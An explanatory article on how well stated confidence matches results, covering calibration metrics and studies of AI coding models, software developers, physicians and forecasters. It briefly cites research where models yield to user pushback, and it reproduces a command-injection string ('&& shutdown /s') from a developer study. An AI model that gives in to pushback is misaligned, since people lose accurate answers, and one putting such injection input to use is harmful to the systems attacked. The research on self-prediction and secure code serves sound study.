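# Stated confidence and actual safety: evidence from skilled professionals and AI systems

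## How stated confidence is measured against results

Stated confidence is a person's or AI system's own estimate, given as a probability or rating, of how likely their answer, output or future conduct is to be correct or safe. Meteorologists, psychologists and medical researchers have long compared such estimates with what happened afterwards. The comparison now matters for AI systems too, because people and other programs act on their outputs, often without checking them closely.

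Suppose a coding model delivers a file with the note "this output is safe, 90%". Testing that file alone cannot show whether the note is trustworthy, because a 90% statement allows for failure one time in ten. The evidence has to be a record of many outputs, with the stated confidence and the result of a behavioural test for each. A behavioural test runs the output or observes the system's conduct and scores it without using the system's own opinion. Skilled professionals can also misjudge their own work. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers were given security-related programming tasks, and many did not recognise that their finished code was insecure, although they knew that security would be evaluated.

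Stated confidence can't be measured against results without knowing which judgments were correct. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies of clinicians' confidence. They found that 20 did not measure or report accuracy, mostly because there was no established right answer to compare with, as happens with real patients. Such studies can describe how confident clinicians felt, but not whether that confidence was justified.

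### Three kinds of self-report

"Confidence" can mean three kinds of claim. An output confidence is about one thing already produced ("this function is secure, 90%"), a competence rating is about a general ability ("I write secure code"), and a conduct prediction is about future behaviour ("I would refuse that request"). These distinctions come from research on metacognition, people's judgement of their own thinking. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) separate judgements about a single instance (local) from those about a longer stretch of performance (global), and judgements made beforehand from those made afterwards.

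In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) predicted that people's confidence in single answers would differ systematically from their estimates of how many answers are right in the long run. Two experiments supported the prediction, and Gigerenzer and colleagues named the difference the confidence-frequency effect. A person's average confidence per answer therefore can't be used as a substitute for their estimate of the overall score, or the other way round.

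A competence rating is also harder to evaluate because there is usually only one. Katyal and Fleming point out that if someone rates their memory highly and then does badly on a memory test, nobody can tell whether they lack insight or tend to give high ratings. Asking for a rating in each subject area helps, but a good average can still mislead. *LADDER* (2026) is a benchmark of how well language models' accuracy in different domains can be reconstructed from noisy user feedback. For 14 of 18 models, applying a single average to every domain came closer to the true accuracy than several domain-by-domain estimators did, even though such an average contains no information about where the model is weak.

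Testing a prediction about conduct requires observing what happens when the situation arises. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked models whether they would decline a request, then sent the same request in a fresh conversation to compare the response with the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to a user's pushback. The predictions correlated with measured behaviour at only 0.04 when models were given just a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they were given the exact test items. A good record on one kind of self-report is therefore weak evidence about another. The measures below apply to whichever kind the record contains.

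### Calibration, the overconfidence gap and ECE

Take a system that produces 100 outputs and attaches to each a probability that it is safe. A behavioural test then gives these results:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Safe | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All (average 0.76) | 100 | 58 | 58% |

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches results, so that about 80% of the outputs rated 0.8 turn out right. In the table, the 0.5 ratings are calibrated. The 0.9 ratings are far too high, since only 60% of those outputs are safe.

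For the formulas, let pᵢ be the confidence attached to output i, let yᵢ be 1 if that output is safe and 0 if it is not, and let N be the number of outputs. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus the actual success rate:

Gap = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

Here that is 0.76 − 0.58 = 0.18. A positive gap means too much confidence and a negative one too little, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. It sorts the outputs into groups of similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence cₖ and success rate aₖ in each group k, and weights it by the group's size nₖ:

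ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

For the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.18. ECE equals the gap because no group is underconfident. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, use the same equality to identify pure overconfidence. They sort confidences into ten groups of equal width, as is common, but a different grouping can give a different ECE for the same data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of grouping.

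### The Brier score

The Brier score dispenses with groups and averages the squared distance between each stated probability and its outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A rating of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the output is safe and 0.81 if it is not, so confident failures dominate the total. In the example, the 0.9 group contributes 16.5, the 0.7 group 7.5 and the 0.5 group 5, for a sum of 29 and a score of 0.29.

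The American meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than their real estimate. The squared distance does this because, on average, a forecaster scores best by reporting the true probability. Brier's version added up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale. Older papers may use his scale, in which case their figures are not directly comparable with recent ones.

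All these measures require only a confidence level for each output and a judgment of whether it is correct, and most benchmarks already provide that judgment. Developers still seldom publish these measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

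### Failures at high confidence

A reader who accepts anything rated 0.8 or higher cares most about the unsafe outputs that get through. The high-confidence failure rate counts them as a share of all outputs, for a threshold τ:

High-confidence failure rate = (number of outputs with pᵢ ≥ τ and yᵢ = 0) / N

With τ = 0.8, the example has 20 such failures in 100 outputs, a rate of 20%. But the reader trusted only 50 of those outputs, and 20 of them (40%) are unsafe.

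The two denominators are easy to confuse. Siddiq and colleagues define False Trust as the share of all outputs that are insecure but rated 0.8 or above, and report about 33% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In their discussion, they treat the 33% as the failure rate among outputs rated 0.8 or above, but that rate must be much higher. At most 14.9% of the model's outputs were secure, so even if all of those were rated 0.8 or above, insecure outputs would make up about 33 of every 48 highly rated outputs, or more than two thirds.

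### Calibration without discrimination

A second system could produce the same 100 outputs, 58 of them safe, but give every output a confidence of 0.58. Its confidence would match its results exactly, so the gap and the ECE would both be 0. Its Brier score would be 0.24, better than the original system's 0.29. But its ratings wouldn't help anyone decide which outputs to check, because safe and unsafe outputs would all have the same rating.

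This system lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to outputs that succeed than to outputs that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe output has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means chance. The constant system scores 0.5, and the original system scores only 0.53 even though its ratings vary.

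A standard decomposition of the Brier score brings both properties into one equation. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) has it in this form, with a for the overall success rate:

Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is calibration error, 0.048 in the example. The term after the minus sign, resolution, grows as the groups' success rates move apart, and here it is only 0.0016. The remaining term, 0.2436, depends only on how often outputs are safe. Replacing the original system's ratings of 0.9 and 0.7 with 0.6, and leaving 0.5 unchanged, would remove the calibration error and lower the Brier score to 0.242. That is only slightly below the constant system's score, because the original ratings contained almost no information about which outputs were safe. Aiyer and colleagues note that medical researchers often use "resolution" for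 a simpler measure, the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. In the example, those averages are 0.77 and 0.75.

The opposite failure is possible as well. Imagine a third system that rates every safe output 0.95 and every unsafe one 0.85.

| Measure | Original ratings | Always 0.58 | 0.95 if safe, 0.85 if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0.18 | 0 | 0.33 |
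| ECE | 0.18 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Unsafe and rated 0.8 or more, share of all outputs | 20% | 0% | 42% |
| Unsafe share of outputs rated 0.8 or more | 40% | no such outputs | 42% |

The third system scores worst on every line except AUROC, but a reader who knew how its ratings relate to results could set the threshold at 0.9 and accept exactly the 58 safe outputs. The code it rates 85% safe fails every time, and a reader who took the ratings at face value would run it. The constant system has a high-confidence failure rate of zero only because it never rates anything above 0.58.

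Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, a measure of discrimination, less interpretable and less useful in deployment, since adding the same amount to every confidence leaves it unchanged. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want evaluators to put discrimination first. The right priority seems to depend on how the reader uses the ratings. Readers need calibration to decide how much risk to accept and discrimination to pick out the outputs that need review. Poor calibration is also easier to correct, which favours Yona and colleagues' view. Anyone with a record of past results can relabel badly scaled ratings, as long as new outputs resemble the old ones, but relabelling can't make ratings informative if they are the same for every output.

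Even a well-calibrated model must withhold many correct answers to reduce its error rate if its discrimination is weak. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers factual questions with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, it still has to withhold about 28%. Filtering works less well in the 100-output example, where accepting only outputs rated 0.8 or more raises the safe share from 58% to 60% but rejects 28 of the 58 safe outputs.

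Both problems occur in real data. Siddiq and colleagues tried a method that generates 20 attempts at a programming task and uses the share that pass the security tests as the confidence for each attempt. The ECE was practically zero, but the confidence is the same for secure and insecure attempts at the same task, and computing it requires the test results it is supposed to predict. In Gondil's experiment, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was good at separating requests it would refuse from requests it would answer, but it predicted refusal far too often, so only 80.0% of its predictions were right and its ECE was 0.216. Its confidence ratings did not identify the mistakes, since 76.3% of the predictions with the top rating were right, a lower share than overall.

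### Why passing tests can hide a security failure

Each formula depends on the verdict yᵢ, which for software can concern two very different properties, functional correctness and security. A program is functionally correct if it meets its specification. It is secure if it also withstands attempts to misuse it. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, even if the software otherwise works.

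Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested separately whether AI-written code works and whether it is secure. They built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six AI agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The instructions described only what the software should do. Hidden functional tests then checked whether it did that, and hidden security tests replayed an attack on the running program. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent produced code that was both functional and secure on 25.1% of tasks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which used different tasks, similarly found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the functionally correct code that agents wrote.

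In one case, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. It wrote 207 lines, compiled the project and tested its work with 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the YAML parser's default setting. Under that setting, tags in an uploaded file determine what kind of object the parser creates, so whoever writes the file can influence what the program builds. Two other models used a restricted version of the parser and passed every test. Both versions handle ordinary archives correctly, so the flaw appears only when an archive is malicious.

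More functional testing would not have revealed this vulnerability unless someone had thought to include an attack. The vulnerabilities that agents most often left open depend on rules that no specification stated, such as which data a response may reveal. Across the six models, 0.7% of attempts at tasks of that type were both functional and secure, compared with 34.3% for memory errors, which can usually be prevented by a local check that careful programmers write anyway. Wu and colleagues also reran some models with one added sentence asking for secure code. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, the share of functional and secure results rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but the functional pass rate fell from 89.1% to 87.6%, so functional tests alone would have shown a slight decline.

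Whether a system looks calibrated can therefore depend on which tests are used to judge its answers. If GPT-5.6-Sol had stated a confidence of 0.9 on every task in the original run, its overconfidence gap would have been about 0.01 against the functional tests and 0.65 against the functional and security tests together. Security tests alone are not an adequate standard, because a program that does nothing passes all of them. So Siddiq and colleagues count code as secure only if it passes the functional tests and no exploit in the test set works, though it may still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody tried.

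The question put to the model has to match the verdict used to score its answer, and the researchers' question did not quite match. They asked for the probability that the code was secure, assuming it passed its functional tests, but scored the answer on whether the code was both functional and secure. On their self-contained tasks, 35.6% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were functional and 14.0% were both functional and secure. A model whose answers were correct on average would have said about 0.39 (14.0 / 35.6) and would still have shown an overconfidence gap of 0.25 (0.39 − 0.14).

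## Experienced developers who believed insecure code was secure

Human programmers leave the same kinds of flaws in working code that attack tests exposed in code written by AI agents. Many of these flaws arise where a program calls a function from a software library through its application programming interface (API). A programmer can use such a function for years without learning how it behaves when an attacker supplies the input. This kind of misunderstanding or oversight is called an API blindspot. The function works as documented, but the way the programmer uses it creates a vulnerability.

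### Functions whose risk is easy to miss

Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *API Blindspots*, tested whether developers notice security risks when they read code. They recruited 109 developers, 70 professionals and 39 advanced students. Each worked through six puzzles, which were short Java programs, and four of the six contained a function known to cause blindspots. For each puzzle, the developer described what the code did, answered a multiple-choice question and rated their confidence in the solution from 1 to 10. The researchers told participants the study was about how developers reason about code, and didn't mention security until it was over.

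One puzzle showed a method called setDate, which changes the date on a web server. It takes text such as "10-12-2015", puts the word DATE in front of it and runs the result as a Windows command through the Java function Runtime.exec(). This works when the text is a date, but the method doesn't check that it is. Someone who enters "10-12-2015 && shutdown /s" changes the date and then switches off the server, because the two ampersands join a second command to the first. The correct answer, one of five options, was that the method might do more than change the date. A tempting wrong answer was that badly formatted text would produce an error. A programmer could prevent the problem by checking the text first, or by accepting only Java's own Date type.

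Blindspots cut the odds of a correct answer by more than half (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.63), but developers felt about as confident on puzzles with a blindspot as on those without. Their confidence was 0.11 points lower on puzzles with a blindspot, and the interval ran from 0.36 lower to 0.15 higher, so the true difference could well be zero.

Oliveira and colleagues compared two kinds of puzzle, not right answers with wrong ones, so developers who recognised the security problem in setDate may still have felt surer than those who didn't. The multiple-choice questions on blindspot puzzles concerned security, without using the word, while those on the other puzzles concerned ordinary behaviour. This difference may explain some of the drop in accuracy. Developers who weren't thinking about attacks probably based their confidence ratings on whether they understood what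 the code normally does, and they often did understand it.

None of years of programming, technical knowledge or Java skill predicted success on the blindspot puzzles. But the estimate for years of programming was so imprecise (an odds ratio of 0.81, with an interval from 0.15 to 4.45) that the study could have missed a large effect in either direction.

*Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, by Brun, Lin and colleagues, provided better evidence on experience by replicating the earlier Java study in Python, with 22 new puzzles and 129 new developers, 91 of them professionals. In one puzzle, a program asks the user for a file path with Python 2's input function, which runs whatever the user types as Python code, so the user can take over the machine. The developers were free to look things up. They solved 74% of the puzzles without blindspots and 36% of those with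 them, an odds ratio of 0.17. In the Java study, the figures were 46% and 29%. The researchers also added a Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. It favoured the conclusion that experience and expertise made no difference.

Brun and colleagues were more cautious about confidence. The combined data from the two studies were too weak to settle whether blindspots affect confidence, and they concluded that they could not determine whether a confident answer was more likely to be right. They also found that blindspots in Python did the most harm in the simplest code and no measurable harm in the most complex, while in Java the harm grew with complexity. They speculate that Python developers take less care over code that looks easy. The developers did rate the Java puzzles as harder, which is consistent with that explanation, but nobody measured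 how carefully they read.

Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026), in *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots*, looked for the cause in how developers think. Dual-process theory, from psychology, distinguishes quick, intuitive judgement from slower, deliberate reasoning, which people use only when something prompts them to. According to this theory, developers get no such prompt from familiar-looking code that works. The researchers gave 37 freelance programmers eight Python puzzles, six with blindspots, as well as the cognitive reflection test and questionnaires on decision-making. The test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

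Blindspots again made the puzzles harder, with an odds ratio of 0.28. Ivory and colleagues describe this as a larger effect than the one Brun's team found, but an odds ratio of 0.28 is a smaller reduction than one of 0.17. Support for dual-process theory is thin. Neither a rational nor an intuitive decision-making style predicted who solved the blindspot puzzles. The reflection test may have measured nothing useful, since 78% of the freelancers answered all three of its original questions correctly, compared with 17% in the research that introduced it. Ivory and colleagues suspect some freelancers asked a chatbot.

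Their data allow a direct test of whether confidence goes with correct answers. In one statistical model, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.23. At that rate, a developer with a 36% chance of being right at a confidence of 5 would have a 56% chance at a confidence of 9. In a second model, which also included ratings of difficulty, effort and familiarity, confidence did not predict correct answers. Those ratings probably overlap with confidence, and 37 people are too few to separate their effects. So developers' confidence may be somewhat higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, even though blindspots barely change its average level.

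The freelancers' ratings of their general competence were a worse guide to how they performed on particular pieces of code. They rated how likely they and the average developer were to introduce five common vulnerabilities into their own software. On average they considered themselves clearly safer than their peers, but how strongly they believed this was unrelated to how many puzzles they solved.

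### Forty-four professionals and no fully secure program

In all the puzzle studies, nobody had asked the developers to think about security, so their confidence was not confidence that the code was secure. Mousavi and colleagues avoided this problem. Their 44 professional developers wrote their own code, knew that reviewers would judge its security, and then rated that security themselves.

Each developer did two tasks in Java. In one, they used the JSSE library to open an encrypted connection to a server. In the other, they used Google's OAuth library to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox without being given the user's password. Every developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers varied the order and which task each person did with Copilot, so that 22 people did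 each task with it and 22 without. The developers had two hours and could search the web.

Two reviewers with security experience then independently compared the programs with a list of known mistakes, and they agreed almost every time. They found at least one mistake in every program they assessed. On the connection task, the server identified itself with a certificate, and programs needed to check both that the certificate came from a trusted issuer and that it named the server they meant to reach. None of the 44 programs made the second check, so an attacker in control of the network could present a valid certificate for some other site, pose as the server and read the traffic. On the Gmail task, every program lacked the "state" value that ties Google's reply to the user's own session, and also lacked PKCE, a safeguard that confirms that the program receiving access is the one that requested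 it.

In a survey after each task, the developers rated their agreement with the sentence "I believe that I solved this task securely" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table gives the number of developers out of 22 in each row, and combines "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree".

| Task | Code worked | Agreed it was secure | Neutral | Disagreed | Fully secure |
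|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection, no AI | 22 | 17 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Encrypted connection, Copilot | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gmail access, no AI | 10 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Gmail access, Copilot | 20 | 17 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Developers agreed that the solution was secure in 62 of the 88 ratings, or 70%, and disagreed in 11. In the unaided Gmail group, 14 developers believed they had solved the task securely, but only ten programs worked, so at least four of the 14 had submitted code that did not work.

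How much overconfidence this amounts to depends on what counts as secure, and "fully secure" is a strict standard. The connection task shows how much the standard matters:

| Standard for the connection task | No AI (of 22) | Copilot (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only certificates from trusted issuers | 20 | 21 |
| Specifies a current version of the encryption protocol | 3 | 4 |
| Checks that the certificate names the right server | 0 | 0 |
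| Developer agreed that the solution was secure | 17 | 14 |

If the programs were judged on the first line alone, 93% would pass and 70% of the developers would have called their work secure, so the group would look slightly underconfident. It was not foolish for a developer to have that standard in mind, but the strict standard is right for the third line, because leaving out that check undoes much of the protection the first line provides. The strict standard is more debatable for the second line, because Mousavi and colleagues counted a program as flawed if it left the protocol version unspecified, which can allow an old, insecure version but does not always do so.

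The ratings are also not probabilities. "Agree" might mean 60% to one developer and 95% to another, so nobody can calculate from them how overconfident the developers were. But the developers were clearly overconfident on average, because their success rate was zero and any average confidence above zero is too high.

The study can't show whether the developers' confidence tracked the quality of their work. AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is undefined here because it requires both successes and failures, and there were no successes. The 11 negative ratings were correct, but that doesn't show insight, since any negative rating would have been correct. Five of them came from the unaided Gmail group, where more than half of the programs did not work, and some of those developers may have meant only that they hadn't finished. Comparing the ratings with the number or seriousness of the mistakes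 would be more informative than comparing them with a pass mark that nobody reached. The same limit applies to an AI model that rates its own code. If the model fails every task, its ratings can still reveal overconfidence, but testing whether they distinguish secure from insecure code requires examples of both.

The developers' conversations with Copilot give some idea of why they were confident. Seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their requests, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review working Gmail code for security, received sensible advice about storing access tokens, and ended the task without following it. The other received code that accepted any certificate, asked Copilot to double-check its security, and got a corrected version.

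Mousavi and colleagues later added a similar request to the end of the 38 conversations they still had. On the connection task, Copilot corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and the missing server-name check in 42%. On the Gmail task, it mentioned neither the missing state value nor the missing PKCE. A developer who asked for a review would often have ended up with better code on the connection task, but might have felt reassured about the Gmail code even though those flaws remained.

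For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers and then watched them code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the engineers put a security requirement in their first request, including some who had just described the relevant vulnerability in the interview. How long they had worked before AI tools arrived did not reliably predict how secure their results were, though a sample of 15 is weak evidence about experience. The study does suggest that developers can know about a risk and still not act on it, which better training in vulnerabilities would not necessarily change.

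### Whether AI assistance makes developers more confident

An AI assistant could also raise confidence directly by producing code that looks finished and professional. The best-known evidence comes from an early experiment with Codex, an OpenAI coding model that newer ones have since replaced. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 33 people access to Codex and had 14 others work without it. Most were undergraduates, and only 15% were professionals. The analysis covered five tasks, including encrypting a message, restricting a program to one folder and adding a record to a database.

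On four of the five tasks, the group with Codex produced secure answers less often than the group without it. On the database task, 36% of the Codex group wrote code that an attacker could subvert by typing database commands into a form, compared with 7% of the other group. Yet on every task, the Codex group rated its answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. The difference appeared even among people whose code was insecure. Among those with insecure answers to the encryption task, Codex users rated their agreement that their solution was secure at 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those who had not used Codex.

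These results are weaker than their reputation suggests. The comparison group had 14 people, so 7% is one person. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for background, the effect of Codex on security was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.056). In the regressions for each task, no difference between the groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The direction of the effect was fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain.

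Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on how developers rated the security of their own code. With and without Copilot, 31 of 44 ratings were positive. Copilot users gave positive ratings less often on the connection task and more often on the Gmail task, where Copilot had also doubled the number of working programs. Copilot users gave three negative ratings and the others gave eight, but numbers this small could easily differ by chance.

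The two studies don't really contradict each other. Perry and colleagues tested mostly students, who had to copy code from a separate window, while the professionals in Mousavi's study had a newer model built into their editor. The later study also couldn't have reproduced one half of the earlier finding, because the developers wrote no fully secure programs without AI assistance, so assistance couldn't reduce the number. Most of the unaided professionals were overconfident about security too, so overconfidence doesn't require an AI assistant. It remains unclear whether an assistant makes it worse, and neither experiment involved the agents that now write whole programs with little supervision.

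### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Experienced developers have also misjudged their speed, which is easier to measure than security. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, recording their screens and logging their own time.

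The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, although with so few people the interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast even larger cuts, of 39% and 38%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for single tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, probably because they did each task only once and never learned how long it would have taken under the other condition. Developers get even less feedback about security. They can see that a program connects to its server, but a missing check on the server's name produces no symptom until someone exploits it.

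The finding that AI slows developers down is probably out of date. Even at the time, METR (2025) considered it much less robust than the finding that people misjudge their speedup. The following February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

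METR considers even these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed the cases where AI helps most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. If so, an estimated 20% speedup that was badly wrong in 2025 could have been about right a year later, even if the developers had not become better at judging their own work.

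It is unclear whether they still overestimate the benefit of AI. In a survey that METR (2026) ran between February and April, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. Their estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. No experiment measured the same people, so these numbers can't be checked directly. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to correct too far.

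## Physicians and weather forecasters: when expert confidence tracks accuracy

Physicians, like programmers, can work for years without finding out which of their judgements were wrong. Researchers therefore often test physicians' confidence on written cases, called vignettes, with known diagnoses.

### Internists facing easier and harder cases

In *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests*, Meyer, Payne and Meeks (2013) gave four case vignettes, two easier and two harder, to 118 American general internists, who treat a wide range of illnesses in adults. Each case unfolded in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage, the internists listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the last stage, they said what else they would want, such as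 more tests, a second opinion or reference material.

The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

A rating of 6.4 out of 10 is closer to a probability than the developers' "agree" was, though it does not strictly mean 64%. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

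The main result doesn't depend on reading the ratings that way. The same physicians rated both kinds of case on the same scale. On the harder cases, their ratings were less than one point lower, but their accuracy was only about a tenth as high. They were overconfident on these cases unless a rating of 6.4 out of 10 meant about a 6% chance of being right, which is hard to believe.

Four cases are too few to show how overconfident internists are in general. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, warn that when many people answer only a few questions, a deceptive question, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, can make the whole group look badly calibrated. A rare disease that looks like a common one could have the same effect, and real patients are not usually chosen to be difficult.

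The more confident internists also requested fewer additional tests, so a physician who was wrongly sure of a diagnosis was less likely to ask for the result that would have revealed the mistake. The internists asked for more reference material on the harder cases, which suggests that they noticed some of the difficulty even though their confidence ratings barely changed.

Other studies of what confident clinicians do are less consistent. Aiyer and colleagues review one in which less confident hospital physicians ordered more tests, and another in which higher confidence was associated with more referrals to specialists. Researchers have linked unnecessary medication to both overconfidence and underconfidence.

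### What experience changes

Of the 77 studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, 33 analysed calibration. Another 24 measured both confidence and accuracy but did not analyse calibration. Some of the 33 found overconfidence and others found underconfidence, which researchers have observed particularly in trainees. The studies also defined "calibration" differently, as some subtracted accuracy from confidence while others measured discrimination.

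Aiyer and colleagues conclude in their abstract that clinicians' confidence was not well calibrated, regardless of experience. They qualify this in the body of the review, where they report that experience did not always improve calibration, but that experienced clinicians seemed better able to identify complex cases and adjust their confidence. Both statements can be true if experienced clinicians lower their confidence on hard cases, but not by enough. Aiyer and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, so their review doesn't show which results deserve more weight.

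Clinicians' confidence and accuracy seem to have partly different causes. Accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. In one study, clinicians became more confident when they received extra details about the patient that had no diagnostic value. In another, errors in the patient's history led both novices and experienced clinicians to the wrong diagnosis, but their confidence stayed fairly high.

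Experience may help clinicians in a way that a single confidence rating does not measure. In one study, experienced clinicians were no more accurate than others in their first diagnoses, but they were more willing to change them and to ask for more information. Only five of the 77 studies recorded confidence before the final diagnosis, so little is known about how confidence changes as a case develops.

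Most of the studies used text vignettes, and confidence may differ at the bedside. Nurses in one study were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

### Rain forecasts in St. Louis

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of experts whose stated probabilities match how often the events occur. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. Its official forecast gives the probability that at least 0.01 inches of precipitation will fall at a point, averaged over all points in the forecast area.

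Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, studied 14 forecasters at the service's St. Louis office between November 1972 and March 1973. On each shift, the forecaster on duty gave probabilities for the next three twelve-hour periods, producing 771 sets of forecasts. Each set included the usual forecast for an average point and an unfamiliar one, the probability of precipitation at at least one of 20 rain gauges spread across the metropolitan area.

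| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation at an average point | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| Precipitation somewhere in the area | 0.240 | 0.332 |

Winkler and Murphy also compared forecasts with results at each level of probability. The familiar forecasts were slightly too high when the stated chance of precipitation was low and slightly too low when it was high, so the forecasters were, if anything, a little underconfident. They also had some ability to tell when precipitation was more likely, since it was more common when they gave it a higher probability.

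The same forecasters did much worse on the area question. Precipitation somewhere in an area must be at least as likely as precipitation at any one point in it, and is usually more likely. If two gauges each had an independent 20% chance of rain, the chance that at least one got wet would be 36%. Real gauges are far from independent, because a storm often covers the whole area, so the difference is smaller, but it still matters. In 689 of the 771 sets, the forecasters gave the area the same probability as the highest they gave any of five points in it. In 59 sets they gave the area a lower probability, which is logically inconsistent.

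A lack of feedback may explain why the forecasters' excellent record on their usual forecasts did not carry over to the closely related area forecasts. Forecast areas generally had one official rain gauge, so forecasters regularly learned whether it had rained there but not whether it had rained anywhere else. Winkler and Murphy suggested that feedback and experience might correct the area forecasts, though they didn't test the idea. Confusion about definitions may also have played a part. In an earlier survey of almost 700 forecasters, 40.1% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area. The response sheets in St. Louis defined each probability, but forecasters may have followed their daily habits instead.

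The experiment covered one winter in one fairly uniform area, and five of the forecasters produced 83% of the forecasts, but evidence from elsewhere is consistent with its results. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) drew on operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature.

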